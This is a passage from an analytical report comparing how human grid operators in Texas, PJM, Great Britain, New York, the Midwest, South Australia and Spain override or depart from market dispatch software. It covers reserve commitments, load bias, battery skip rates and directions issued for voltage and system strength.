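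Skiles and Long said ERCOT would look for better ways to classify commitments, including a category for those with both causes. The total of 821 could also be broken down further. It combines recommendations that operators accepted with plants they added themselves, and it leaves out recommendations they refused.

### The dispute over ERCOT's reserves

The monitor argues that ERCOT keeps more reserves than it needs. The monitor bases this on physical responsive capability, the amount of reserves ERCOT could use immediately if something failed. From 2016 to 2022, this averaged about 5,000 MW and was below 3,000 MW for 30 to 160 hours a year. In 2025, it averaged more than 11,000 MW and fell below 6,500 MW for only 106 hours. It has not been below 3,000 MW since 2023.

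McDonald attributes most of the increase to new solar farms and batteries. In his view, ERCOT became more cautious even as the grid gained a surplus, and the excess reserves hold down the energy prices that are supposed to encourage investment in new plants.

In ERCOT's first reply to the monitor's 2025 report, *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, Collins (2026) agreed that commitments outside the market are undesirable and that ERCOT should avoid them as far as possible. He also agreed that inaccurate battery plans had affected these commitments. But he denied that they are "a fundamental feature of conservative operations" and rejected physical responsive capability as an accurate measure of how tight supply is. He promised a fuller response for ERCOT's September 2026 board meeting.

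The evidence from 2021 to 2023 favours the monitor's view of the role of commitments. Capacity commitments rose from zero to 7,166 resource-hours within two years of the storm, and operators issued instructions further in advance. The evidence from late 2025 is more favourable to ERCOT. Its operators had instructions to wait whenever they safely could, and on 21 October they accepted almost none of the software's 07:00 recommendations. Both sides could be right about different years, particularly if ERCOT now buys more of its extra reserves in the market.

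There were still 821 commitments and overrides in the first ten months of 2025, an average of more than two a day. ERCOT reported in a presentation that activity had increased over the past year.

The disagreement about measuring reserves is harder to settle. According to McDonald, ERCOT argues that the grid needs more reserves than it used to because wind and solar output can drop and batteries run out. A measure of current reserves doesn't show how long they will last. A battery and a gas plant that can each add 100 MW count the same in that measure at 19:00, but the battery may be empty by 21:00.

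McDonald replied that if these risks were substantial, shortages would have become more frequent, but they have become much rarer. This argument is weak by itself, because shortages would also become rarer if ERCOT's caution was working. ERCOT similarly objected that the measure includes capacity from its own interventions. The monitor therefore adjusted the figures for commitments and for customers that ERCOT pays to cut their demand in emergencies, and still found a surplus in 2025.

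The adjustment addresses the objection for an ordinary year. It is less informative about an event like the 2021 storm, because a few mild years would not reveal that risk. The monitor's own 2024 report warns that batteries may be of limited use in a long freeze because they could run down early.

In its 2024 report, the monitor also calls for transparent criteria for individual decisions, based on objective risks to reliability, in place of "an arbitrarily conservative operational approach". ERCOT's September 2025 procedure includes minimum capacity margins, but when the forecast falls below one of them, the written instruction is to inform the shift supervisor. The procedure leaves people to decide how many plants to commit.

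ERCOT and the monitor are closer on how to decide the amount of reserves to buy in the market. In *ERCOT Staff Response to IMM 2024 State of the Market Report* (Collins, 2025), ERCOT agreed in principle with the monitor's proposal to base purchases on the probability of a shortage and planned to use a probabilistic method for two types of reserve in 2026. They still disagreed about batteries. The monitor wanted providers of the slower type to be able to sustain their output for one hour, while ERCOT insisted on four hours.

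## How operators choose among or depart from software solutions in PJM and Great Britain

PJM operators choose between complete dispatch schedules for the same few minutes, whereas operators in Texas accept or refuse extra plants one by one. In Great Britain, operators buy increases and cuts in output from individual plants and batteries, and the system operator later compares those purchases with the cheapest ones available.

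### PJM's dispatch cases

PJM's dispatch software solves several scenarios, which can differ in load bias, PJM's version of California's load adjustments. PJM calls each solution a case. An operator approves one case, and PJM sends the output levels from that case to the plants.

The operator's choice also affects prices. PJM (2020) explained in a July filing with FERC that a separate program calculates locational prices, using input data from the approved case guiding dispatch at the time.

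According to PJM training slides (2020), the bias should generally stay within 1,000 MW either way in normal operations, "with adjustments made as necessary during certain conditions". That limit is about 1% of PJM's average load in 2025, while California's average evening addition to its 15-minute market is about 6% of average load there. The slides also break down the cases that operators approved in May 2020.

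| PJM scenario | Approved cases | Share | Average bias | Range of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,146 | 23% | +325 MW | −1,500 to +2,000 MW |
| 0 | 4,831 | 51% | −186 MW | −2,500 to +1,500 MW |
| 1 | 2,439 | 26% | −691 MW | −2,600 to +1,200 MW |

The average biases are about 500 MW apart, so the scenarios look like a middle case with a higher and a lower alternative. If so, operators chose one of the alternatives 49% of the time. These choices are not overrides, because all three cases are software solutions.

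Operators approved 9,416 cases during the month, slightly more than one for each of its 8,928 five-minute intervals. The average bias in these cases was −200 MW. In a second program, which looks further ahead and recommends starting or releasing gas turbines, the approved cases had an average bias of +207 MW. Operators therefore planned for about 400 MW more demand when deciding which turbines to run than when setting output. California's operators likewise add more in the earlier runs. A large positive bias in PJM's look-ahead program will most likely produce recommendations to start turbines. Because a turbine's minimum running time defaults to two hours, the effect can outlast the concern that led the operator to add the bias.

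### Shortages in the software and in the price

The operator's choice of case matters most when reserves are nearly short. Suppose that plants A and B, which can produce 600 MW together, have to meet demand of 540 MW and keep 50 MW in reserve. With no bias, they have 60 MW to spare, and the price is B's $40 per megawatt-hour. If the operator approves a case with a bias of +20 MW, only 40 MW is left and the software calculates a reserve shortage of 10 MW. If the market rules value missing reserves at $300 per megawatt-hour, the price rises to $340, so increasing demand by less than 4% raises the price more than eightfold.

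PJM's software finds reserve shortages far more often than PJM applies shortage pricing. In 2025, at least one software solution showed a reserve shortage in 5,496 five-minute intervals, or 5.2% of the year, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the annual report of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics. More than one solution showed a shortage in 1,824 intervals. PJM used shortage pricing in 147 intervals, including 79 during the June heatwave.

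The software therefore calculated a shortage in about 37 intervals for every one that PJM priced as a shortage. This ratio doesn't show how many real shortages went unpriced, because a case that assumes an extra 500 MW of demand may show a shortage only because of that assumption, and the operator may have had good reason to think the demand wouldn't appear. The 1,824 intervals in which at least two solutions showed a shortage are somewhat stronger evidence, but both solutions could have assumed too much demand. To judge the operators' choices, an analyst would need to know the bias in each case, the reserves PJM actually had, and why the operator preferred one case to another.

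The monitor objects to the discretion itself. Since 2018, it has recommended that PJM define clear criteria for approving cases, including those that show shortages. It rates this recommendation as high priority and considers it partially adopted. Under PJM's rules, the dispatch software is now the basis for approving a shortage case, but the rules don't cover the choice between cases or the load bias. In the example, such a rule would require the software to calculate a shortage before the price could rise to $340, but the operator could still decide whether to approve the case with the shortage.

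The monitor argues that high prices should occur only when supply is scarce, with transparent triggers based on measured reserves. That standard would rule out both a shortage price caused by an excessive bias and a normal price during a real shortage.

In June 2019, a committee of PJM's members approved the monitor's request to examine how PJM runs, approves and prices its cases. RTO Insider reported that members later endorsed PJM's proposal to fix problems with five-minute dispatch and pricing, but urged PJM to keep looking for solutions. The monitor's 2026 report still lists case choice and load bias as gaps in the rules.

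Shortage pricing has continued in 2026. PJM counted 22 intervals with shortage pricing in January (PJM, 2026) and, in a later presentation, 41 in July (PJM, 2026). These counts could rise because supply is tighter or because operators approve more of the cases that show shortages. Distinguishing between these causes would require data on the cases that operators did not approve.

Comparing cases can also miss interventions that affect all of them. For example, PJM lowers line limits in the dispatch software below the lines' actual limits, a practice the monitor objects to. If every case for an interval uses the same lowered limit, the cases can agree perfectly even though the decision to lower it affected them all.

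### Skips in Great Britain

Great Britain has no central day-ahead schedule like PJM's. Generator owners decide how much to produce and tell the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in advance. NESO's operators then adjust total output through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which owners submit offers to raise output and bids to lower it. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, an article by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports that operators took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026.

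Operators skip an offer when they pass over it and accept a more expensive one. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) describes how NESO measures this. For each five-minute period, NESO adds up the energy operators accepted. It then ranks the available offers by price and finds the cheapest set that would have supplied the same amount. An offer in that set is "in merit", and any part of it operators did not accept counts as skipped.

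Skip rate = skipped energy ÷ accepted energy

NESO calculates bids separately and ranks them from the highest price to the lowest, because a plant owner who cuts output normally saves fuel and pays NESO for the reduction.

Suppose that operators need 10 MWh from the following offers.

| Offer | Available | Price per MWh | Accepted | Cheapest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4 MWh | £60 | 0 MWh | 4 MWh |
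| Gas plant D | 6 MWh | £80 | 6 MWh | 6 MWh |
| Gas plant E | 8 MWh | £100 | 4 MWh | 0 MWh |

Operators skipped 4 of the 10 MWh, so the skip rate is 40%. Accepting E instead of the battery cost an extra £40 per MWh, or £160 in total. If E's price had been £61 per MWh, the skip rate would still be 40%, but the extra cost would be £4.

NESO makes this comparison the next day, using data on everything that was on offer. It does not compare the operators' instructions with the software's recommendations at the time, so it could record a skip even when an operator followed a bad recommendation exactly.

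### Which skips count

Price is only one reason to choose a plant. A battery behind a full transmission line, for example, cannot get its energy to customers. NESO therefore removes unsuitable options in stages and recalculates the rate each time.

| Stage | What NESO removes or sets apart |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the ranking uses price alone |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms |
| 2 | Actions that would worsen a full line, idle plants that need very long notice, and purchases made to relieve a line |
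| 3 | Other purchases flagged as serving the grid's needs rather than the overall energy balance |
| 4 | Actions that would reverse one already taken |
| 5 | Idle plants that need 31 minutes or more to start, or must stay on or off that long; pumped-storage plants switching directly between pumping and generating |

In the example, the rate falls from 40% to zero if the battery is behind a full line, because D and E are then the cheapest plants that could have helped. But removing an offer doesn't always remove the skip. If a second battery had been available elsewhere at £70, it would have moved up the ranking, and operators would have skipped it instead.

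The rate also depends on which purchases go into the denominator. Suppose operators also bought 10 MWh from another plant to support voltage. NESO's broader rate includes this energy, so the 4 MWh that operators skipped is divided by 20 MWh, giving 20%. Its narrower rate excludes purchases made for such reasons, so the same 4 MWh is divided by 10 MWh, giving 40%. NESO's headline figure is the narrower rate after stage 5.

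Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) estimates that operators skipped between 56 and 213 GWh of battery energy in January 2025, depending on the choice of stage.

NESO reissued all its skip rate datasets in May 2025, partly to correct how it had treated the last offer needed to meet the requirement, and again that November to fix a bug in how it removed plants that need long notice (NESO, *Skip Rate*, 2026). Figures that analysts copied from the site before the November reissue may not match the current data.

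### The battery owners' complaint and bulk dispatch

Battery owners had been complaining about skips for more than a year before NESO published a method for measuring them. In 2023 their trade body, the Electricity Storage Network, wrote that operators had skipped large batteries 80% of the time between November 2022 and May 2023. The consultancy LCP Delta then reviewed skips for the system operator and found higher rates for battery offers, 93% in 2023 and 83% from January to July 2024. Some met other needs of the grid, but LCP Delta could not explain many of the skips.

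In September 2024, a group of developers including Zenobē, Eelpower, Harmony Energy and Field wrote to the government and the system operator, arguing that skips were holding back investment and raising customers' bills (Green, 2024, *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*). The developers had a financial interest in more dispatch, but NESO accepted much of the criticism. *Skip rates*, a page on NESO's website, now says that the rates are too high and that NESO's decisions have lacked transparency.

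NESO answered the letter with four short-term actions, including an updated dispatch algorithm, more control-room resources and a published definition of skips (Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP*). It also promised reserve services that would give operators other ways to manage the grid, and a strategic review of dispatch.

Operators probably skipped batteries partly because dispatching them took more work. Getting 200 MW from one large gas plant takes a single instruction, while getting it from 20 MW batteries takes ten. In December 2023, the system operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which can optimise hundreds of instructions to batteries and small plants and send them with one command. Technical problems forced it to suspend this bulk dispatch almost immediately, and it tried again in January 2024. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*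 reported that about half of the energy operators instructed from batteries soon went through the platform.

Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average daily energy that operators dispatched from batteries rose by 425%, and the number of instructions rose by 1,347%. The average instruction therefore shrank by about 64%, as one would expect if small instructions had become much easier to send. For small plants, energy rose by 31% and instructions by 72%.

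These figures don't isolate the platform's effect, because the battery fleet was growing too. NESO also can't compare skip rates before and after the launch, because it did not keep the data needed to apply its present method to periods before December 2024. The drop from 93% to 83% reported by LCP Delta is consistent with an improvement in early 2024, but those rates come from an earlier analysis and should not be compared directly with NESO's later ones.

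### Rates in 2025 and 2026

NESO's headline rate fell during 2025 and rose again in the summer of 2026. The table combines rates from Dyke, NESO's answers to industry questions, and NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). The rates for July 2025 and the battery rate for June 2026 are calculated from the energy volumes in the July report.

| Month | All technologies | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
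| January 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| July 2025 | 42% | 44% |
| December 2025 | 32% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 31% | – |
| May 2026 | 30% | – |
| June 2026 | 35% | 40% |
| July 2026 | 39% | 44% |

The average for 2025 was 39%, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026). NESO aimed for an average of 30% from January to June 2026 but averaged 31%. The improvement looks larger from January to December than from one July to the next, when the drop was only 2.4 percentage points.

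The overall skip rate fell only slightly, partly because batteries, which operators skipped more often than other technologies, made up more of the cheapest set. In July 2026, operators accepted 615 GWh for energy balancing and skipped 241 GWh of cheaper options. Batteries made up 374 GWh of the cheapest set, or 61%, compared with 28% a year earlier. Their skip rate stayed at about 44%, while the rate for everything else fell from about 41% to 31%. With the previous July's mix of technologies, the overall rate would have been about 35% instead of 39%. The skip rate fell from 38% to 26% for combined-cycle gas plants and from 77% to 49% for pumped storage.

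NESO links the rise in June and July to periods of low or negative prices, changing conditions and technical limits. In some cases, operators committed slower plants early and saved batteries for later, then ended up skipping the batteries when conditions changed.

Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) reports that NESO took only 5% of the battery offers that were in merit in August 2026, down from 12% a year earlier, although those offers were £35 per megawatt-hour cheaper than gas. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much energy over the whole summer as in 2025, but NESO took almost exactly the same amount as it had that year.

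Both accounts may be right. Suppose that NESO needs 10 MWh, batteries offer 40 MWh at prices below gas, and operators take 5 MWh from batteries and 5 MWh from gas. The cheapest 10 MWh would all have come from batteries, so NESO's method gives a skip rate of 50%. But operators took only 12.5% of the cheap battery offers. If batteries offer 80 MWh the next year and nothing else changes, the skip rate stays at 50%, while the share taken falls to about 6%. Battery owners concerned about income will care about the share taken. NESO's skip rate is the better measure of whether operators met the need cheaply, because they needed only 10 of the 80 MWh offered.

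### Causes of skips

NESO's investigation found little sign that individual operators' decisions drive the skip rate. NESO and the consultancy Baringa Partners tested 25 hypotheses and finished the main analysis in April 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* rates each cause as weak, moderate or strong. As a rough guide, a weak cause changes the skip rate by less than 0.5% and a strong one by more than 2%.

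| Possible cause | Rating |
|---|---|
| Plants holding capacity for automatic frequency control | Strong |
| Plants contracted to provide some types of reserve | Strong |
| Purchases in one zone while a cheaper option in another goes unused | Strong |
| The control room's optimised dispatch advice | Moderate |
| The Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Keeping capacity free before a peak | Moderate |
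| Individual operators' decisions | Weak |
| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak |

The first two causes are largely measurement problems. If a battery is holding 4 MWh to correct a sudden change in frequency, its offer may look available even though the operator is right not to use it. NESO has changed its method to account for frequency control and plans to do the same for reserves.

Dividing dispatch by zone could cause skips even when each operator chooses correctly. Suppose the control room needs 10 MWh and splits it equally between two zones, with one operator buying the cheapest 5 MWh in each. If the operator for the second zone pays £100 while another 5 MWh is available in the first zone at £60, NESO would record a skip of 5 MWh.

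The weak rating for operators' decisions deserves some caution because NESO was investigating its own control room and acknowledges clear limitations in this part of the work. In the anonymised data, skips were only weakly related to operators' total experience. The relationship was moderate for people with fewer shifts in the data, but a few unusual shifts could produce that by chance. NESO's attempt to model all the causes together was inconclusive.

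An operator's judgement is also hard to separate from the tools and working practices around it. NESO classes zonal allocation and the practice of keeping capacity free as "operational discretion", along with individual decisions. If the operators in a control room all skip batteries in much the same way, an analysis of differences between them would not detect the habit.

NESO is changing some of the tools. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, it planned to let operators set a limit on a group of plants behind a line from April 2026 and have the optimiser choose among them. Batteries had until 5 November 2026 to start reporting how much energy they can deliver or absorb. NESO expects these reports to help operators schedule batteries but has not yet worked out how they will affect skip rates. ERCOT's experience with inaccurate battery plans suggests that the quality of the reports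 will matter.

### When skipping the cheaper offer saves money

NESO's method treats each five-minute period separately, so some of the skips it counts reduce the total cost of balancing. Suppose the battery in the earlier example holds only 4 MWh and cannot recharge before the evening. At 17:00 its offer price is £60 per megawatt-hour, and gas costs £100. Operators expect to need another 4 MWh at 19:00, when they think gas will cost £200.

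If operators use the battery at 17:00, they pay £240 for its energy and £800 for gas at 19:00, or £1,040 in total. If they save the battery for 19:00, they pay £400 for gas at 17:00 and £240 for the battery, or £640 in total. Saving the battery is £400 cheaper, but NESO records a skip at 17:00. Using it at 17:00 produces no skip, because the battery is empty by 19:00.

Batteries behind a full line create a similar problem. If a battery's owner plans to sell power that the line cannot carry, operators can accept the battery's bid to stop. The battery still has its charge, so the owner may try to sell again in the next half-hour, and operators then have to pay to stop it again. An operator who expects this may reduce the output of a wind farm or gas plant instead, even if the battery's bid looks better at that moment. The shortlist in NESO's October 2026 consultation included dispatching generation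 ahead of such batteries and limiting how many times a battery can cycle while the line is full. Under the first option, some of the choices that now count as skips would follow a rule.

The headline rate leaves out much of this activity because it covers energy balancing. This gap matters because the developers' 2024 letter complained specifically about skips in managing the network. In March 2026, NESO finished a separate method for measuring skips behind full lines (*Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints*, 2026). In August, it said it would start reporting the results later in the year.

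Calculating the cost of each skip helps to distinguish those that cost £4 from those that cost £160. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated NESO's cost calculations and got exactly the same results. It did not check the underlying lists of available offers, so an offer listed by mistake would have the wrong cost in both sets of results.

Even an accurate cost for one five-minute period doesn't show whether the operator made a mistake. If gas costs £200 at 19:00, the operator's decision to save the battery at 17:00 saves £400. If gas turns out to cost £70 instead, using the battery early would have cost £520 in total and saving it still costs £640, so the same decision wastes £120. The skip rate and the extra £160 paid at 17:00 are the same on both evenings.

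## Manual commitments for voltage and local reliability in New York, the Midwest, Australia and Spain

Operators in New York, the American Midwest, South Australia and Spain order some plants to run because of where those plants connect to the grid, even when others could supply the same energy for less. In the three-plant market, an operator who starts plant C to support voltage gives this kind of order. California's operators do the same through exceptional dispatch.

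The four markets differ in how they decide which plants run. New York's system operator and MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, choose a day ahead which plants will run, using software that includes many grid limits. Spain's day-ahead market leaves out the limits of the national grid, and the system operator corrects the result afterwards. Australia's main market has no binding day-ahead schedule, so owners decide when to start their plants.

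### Reactive power, voltage and system strength

On an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. Motors, transformers and power lines build up and release magnetic fields in every cycle, which makes the current lag behind the voltage. Part of the flow then moves back and forth without delivering any energy on average. This part is reactive power, which engineers measure in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). It combines with useful power like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

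total flow² = useful power² + reactive power²

If plant C supplies 100 MW of real power and 75 MVAr of reactive power, its generator has to carry 125 MVA of apparent power. The energy market pays C only for the 100 MW.

Voltage falls where the grid has too little reactive power and rises where it has too much. Equipment can fail when voltage is too low, and high voltage raises the risk of disconnections and serious breakdowns, according to *La gestión de las redes el sistema eléctrico* (2025), a report by Spain's industrial engineers (CGCOII).

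The same transmission line can make voltage too low or too high, depending on how heavily it is loaded. It absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current, and it produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, even when it carries almost no power. Voltage therefore sags on hot afternoons, when heavily loaded lines absorb more than they produce, and rises on mild spring nights, when lightly loaded lines produce a surplus. A generator can correct either problem by supplying or absorbing reactive power, but only if it is nearby.

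System strength is how well the voltage at one point on the grid keeps its regular wave during a disturbance such as a short circuit. Large gas, coal, nuclear and hydro generators are synchronous, meaning they spin in step with the grid and help create the wave. Most solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through electronic inverters, many of which measure the existing wave and follow it. If the wave becomes too distorted, these inverters may disconnect or make the disturbance worse.

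A grid company can also install synchronous condensers. These are spinning machines much like generators, but they burn no fuel and sell no energy. They draw a little power to keep turning, and they control voltage and strengthen the grid around them.

The owner of plant C has no reason to run it for voltage support, because its $70 offer is above the $40 energy price. A price above $70 would bring C on, but it would also pay plants A and B more for energy, even though the grid needs voltage support from C. A separate market for local voltage support could pay C directly, but C might be the only seller.

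### Commitments in New York

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) can commit a plant for reliability before the day-ahead market chooses the cheapest schedule, while it does so, or after the market closes. Local utilities can request the early commitments. Potomac Economics, which also monitors this market, counts the days on which operators committed plants outside the market. The table combines counts from the *Quarterly Report on the New York ISO Electricity Markets* (Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Chen, 2025) and its next two editions (Patton, LeeVanSchaick and colleagues, 2025).

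| Reason for commitment | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Total (of 273 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reserves in New York City | 28 days | 50 days | 30 days | 108 (40%) |
| Local reserves in the North Country | 75 days | 12 days | 8 days | 95 (35%) |
| High voltage on Long Island | 19 days | 58 days | 17 days | 94 (34%) |

The local reserves protect areas that could lose two lines or plants in succession. Suppose part of the city uses 500 MW, supplied by three lines that can carry 250 MW each. If one line fails, the other two can carry exactly the 500 MW it needs. If a second fails, the area is 250 MW short. A local plant that takes six hours to start can help only if it is already running, so operators commit it in advance. The market software does not include the full requirement for these areas.

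High voltage on Long Island usually occurs when demand is low. The local utility used to manage it mostly by switching lines off, which pushes more current through the remaining lines and makes them absorb more reactive power. Since 2024, it has more often asked for large steam turbines to run instead. The monitor attributes the rise in commitments to this change in practice, so the rise isn't evidence that high voltage became more common.

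From April to June 2025, NYISO paid $2.0 million to plants committed to control high voltage. Switching lines off led to about $4 million in congestion shortfalls, which arise when the grid can carry less than an earlier stage of the market assumed. Operators used both methods during the quarter, so these amounts don't show which would have been cheaper alone.

On the eastern end of Long Island, operators have the opposite problem. After a short circuit on a hot day, air-conditioner motors can stall and draw so much reactive power that voltage is slow to recover. Patton and colleagues found that operators needed oil-fired plants there on 52 days from July to September to guard against this. They estimated that including the requirement in the software would have raised the local price by an average of about $37 per megawatt-hour. A company thinking of building a battery there can learn very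 little about the need from the current price.

Plants that are essential in one small area can also submit high offers. Outside New York City, when operators dispatch a plant for local congestion, it can generally offer up to $100 per megawatt-hour or 300% above its estimated cost, whichever is lower, before the system operator steps in. If plant C's cost were $70, it could offer $170. For plants committed for local reserves, the margin is $10 or 10%, so C could offer no more than $80. From July to September, nearly $1 million in uplift went to plants that could raise their offers well above cost because no other plant could relieve a local constraint.

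Operators sometimes protect a local area without committing a plant. From late December 2024 to 1 February 2025, they reduced the limit on imports from PJM by up to 700 MW to protect one line in western New York, because the market software did not include the failure that worried them. The monitor puts the resulting congestion shortfalls at $26 million over 40 days. Operators also ordered wind farms to cut output to protect the same line, and the commitment counts include neither these orders nor the import reductions.

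NYISO has partly automated its response to thunderstorms. When it declares a thunderstorm alert, the real-time software receives a prepared set of stricter grid limits, according to NYISO's *Operations Performance Metrics Monthly Report* (2026). Operators decide when the limits apply, and the software then selects which plants change output.

### The monitor's test of whether a commitment was needed

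The monitor uses information from the day-ahead and real-time markets to check New York City's reserve commitments against the demand forecast, the plants and lines in service, and the failures that operators had to prepare for. If the software would have chosen a committed plant anyway, the monitor classes the plant's energy as economic. If not, the monitor looks for a specific reliability requirement that the plant met, and classes the commitment as "verified" if it finds one.

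Even a verified commitment usually provides more than the grid needs. In the monitor's example, a 100 MW plant covers a need of 50 megawatt-hours over two hours but must stay on for five. The commitment amounts to 500 megawatt-hours, 450 more than needed.

| Share of committed megawatt-hours in New York City | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 29% | 16% | 52% |
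| Verified | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Not verified | 45% | 62% | 23% |
| Verified and needed (part of the verified share) | 4% | 7% | 7% |

The last row is the verified share multiplied by the fraction of it that the monitor considered necessary. In every quarter, at most 7% of the committed energy met an identified need that the market would not have met by itself.

Operators could not necessarily have avoided the other 93%. In the monitor's example, they could not run a quarter of the plant for two hours and then switch it off. The monitor proposes including the local reserve requirements in the software and its prices, which would pay smaller resources such as batteries to meet them.

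"Not verified" is also a weaker finding than "unnecessary". The monitor suggests that some of these commitments were likely made because the demand forecast was too high at the time, or because the local utility had a requirement that it did not tell NYISO about. A commitment based on a high forecast looks unnecessary only in hindsight, and one made to meet an undisclosed requirement may have been necessary all along.

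The improvement in the third quarter was smaller than it appears in the table, because the software would have chosen over half of the committed energy anyway. Excluding energy the software would have chosen, the unverified share was 63% in the first quarter, 74% in the second and 47% in the third. Days with city commitments also fell from 50 to 30. The monitor attributes the drop in commitments to new transmission into the city's 138-kilovolt network.

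NYISO has acted on some of the monitor's criticism. While two lines into the Greenwood area of Brooklyn were out of service, the software could not model the failure of a particular circuit breaker, so operators covered the risk by running local plants outside the market, which cost nearly $8 million in uplift. In late April 2025, NYISO added the breaker arrangement to its market models.

It has not yet done the same for the wider reserve requirements or the voltage requirement in eastern Long Island. The monitor still recommended both changes in May 2026, when LeeVanSchaick (2026) presented *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report* to NYISO's members. He also said that operators made fewer commitments outside the market in 2025 than in 2024, and that reserve prices rose partly as a result.

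### Local emergencies in MISO

MISO has its own category for these orders, called voltage and local reliability commitments. Its software can make some of these commitments when engineers express the need as a limit on imports into an area, as in Eldridge's slides. Operators must handle the needs that can't be expressed as such a limit.

Voltage problems can force operators to cut off customers. Potomac Economics (2025) reported that voltage problems in MISO and the Southwest Power Pool led to a 27 MW cut in supply to customers near their shared boundary on 2 April 2025, during four days of severe storms. An extra plant helps in such a case only if it is close enough and the lines between it and the customers still work.

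On 16 September 2025, MISO's operators declared a transmission emergency after a major 500-kilovolt part of the network failed and two constraints became overloaded. They then intervened in several ways in quick succession to avoid cutting firm demand (Potomac Economics, 2025). They raised the maximum penalty for the overloads to $8,000 per megawatt-hour, which allowed the software to use much more expensive measures to relieve them. They also started 700 MW of generation, dispatched two plants into output ranges that their owners had offered only for emergencies, and manually changed the output of a nuclear unit and three other large units.

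The 700 MW overstates how much capacity operators added to the day's schedule because it includes plants that already had day-ahead commitments and were started early. If plant C was due to start at 18:00 and an operator started it at 15:00, only the first three hours were additional. A list of commitments would also leave out the higher penalty and the changes to plants that were already running, which may have relieved the lines just as much.

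Some local constraints may be tighter than necessary. A power line can carry more in cold weather because the air cools it. MISO has several ways to accept limits that reflect the current temperature, but fewer than 20% of the constraints that affected its dispatch were adjusted for it. When a limit is too low, the system operator may start plants or change their output to reduce a flow that the line could have carried safely.

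The monitor's overall view of MISO is more favourable than its view of New York City. Potomac Economics (2025) credits improvements in how MISO commits plants outside the market for "very low uplift costs" in summer 2025. Real-time guarantee payments were $9.6 million for the quarter, up 86% from the previous summer. Chicago gas prices had risen by 57%, so the increase is poor evidence that operators committed many more plants. The payments also cover commitments for reasons other than voltage and local reliability.

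### Directions in South Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) can direct a plant to run when owners' plans would leave the grid insecure. Australian regulators distinguish reliability, which means having enough supply to meet demand, from security, which means staying within technical limits and being able to withstand a failure (AEMC, *RASR Explanatory Statement*, 2026). South Australia's grid can therefore be insecure even when it has far more wind and solar power than it needs.

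AEMO works out which combinations of synchronous generators would keep the state's grid stable. On a sunny, windy day, the price may fall below zero and the owners of gas plants may plan to shut down. If the plants that remain don't match any of these combinations, AEMO gives owners time to change their plans. If the owners don't, it directs a plant to start or stay on.

Owners have a good reason to wait for a direction. If the market price is −A$20 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant's fuel costs A$100, the plant loses A$120 on every megawatt-hour it sells. Under a direction, it receives the 90th percentile of market prices over the previous twelve months. If that figure is A$150, the plant receives A$150 per megawatt-hour even while the market price is negative.

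An owner whose costs are higher can claim more. AEMO must refer any claim it considers unreasonable to an independent expert, according to its *Independent Expert Report*. For directions in the last weeks of 2025, AEMO did not nominate the expert until 6 March 2026, so the final cost of a direction may be unknown for months.

Synchronous condensers have reduced the need for gas plants. ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, installed four of them in 2021, which let AEMO lower the usual minimum from four large synchronous generating units to two. AEMO still issues directions, because low prices can lead owners to shut down the last two units. But if owners already plan to run two units, AEMO no longer has to order another two to run.

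Project EnergyConnect, a new line to New South Wales, could reduce the requirement further by making South Australia less likely to be cut off from the rest of the grid. AEMO and the energy regulator were still corresponding about its effects in mid-2026 (AEMO, *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect*, 2026).

AEMO also issues directions in South Australia because rooftop solar panels can supply so much power that demand on the main grid almost disappears. Synchronous generators cannot run below their minimum output, so there must be enough demand to absorb it. A charging battery can provide that demand.

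AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* lists directions for this reason on six days in November and December 2025. The three in November all went to the battery at Torrens Island, near Adelaide. Energy-Storage.news' *AGL's Torrens Island BESS in South Australia hit by a second AEMO direction* reports that the same battery received a direction from 07:00 to 14:00 on 9 March. These directions should not count as directions for system strength, although both kinds keep the grid secure when solar output is high.

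The compensation rules suit gas plants better than batteries. A gas plant's loss is mostly its fuel cost minus what it earns. A battery can lose money because a direction stops it from charging at a cheaper hour or leaves it with the wrong amount of energy for the evening. Calculating that loss requires an estimate of what the owner would otherwise have done. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* reports that payments do not always match battery operators' actual losses, and that Australian authorities are discussing better estimates.

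More batteries may make these directions rarer. Batteries across the eastern and southern market charged 872 MW more during the day in early 2026 than a year earlier, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026). Owners who charge at midday because power is cheap add demand without being directed to. This helps South Australia only when the batteries are in the state or the lines out of it have spare capacity.

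### Spain's second schedule

In Spain, the system operator, Red Eléctrica, routinely changes the market's schedule every day. The day-ahead market first matches buyers and sellers to produce a base schedule. Red Eléctrica then tests whether the grid could run safely on that schedule. If it could not, Red Eléctrica adds plants in some places and reduces output elsewhere to keep supply equal to demand. The problems it solves, known in Spanish rules as "technical restrictions", include overloaded lines as well as voltage problems. Red Eléctrica can make further changes in real time.

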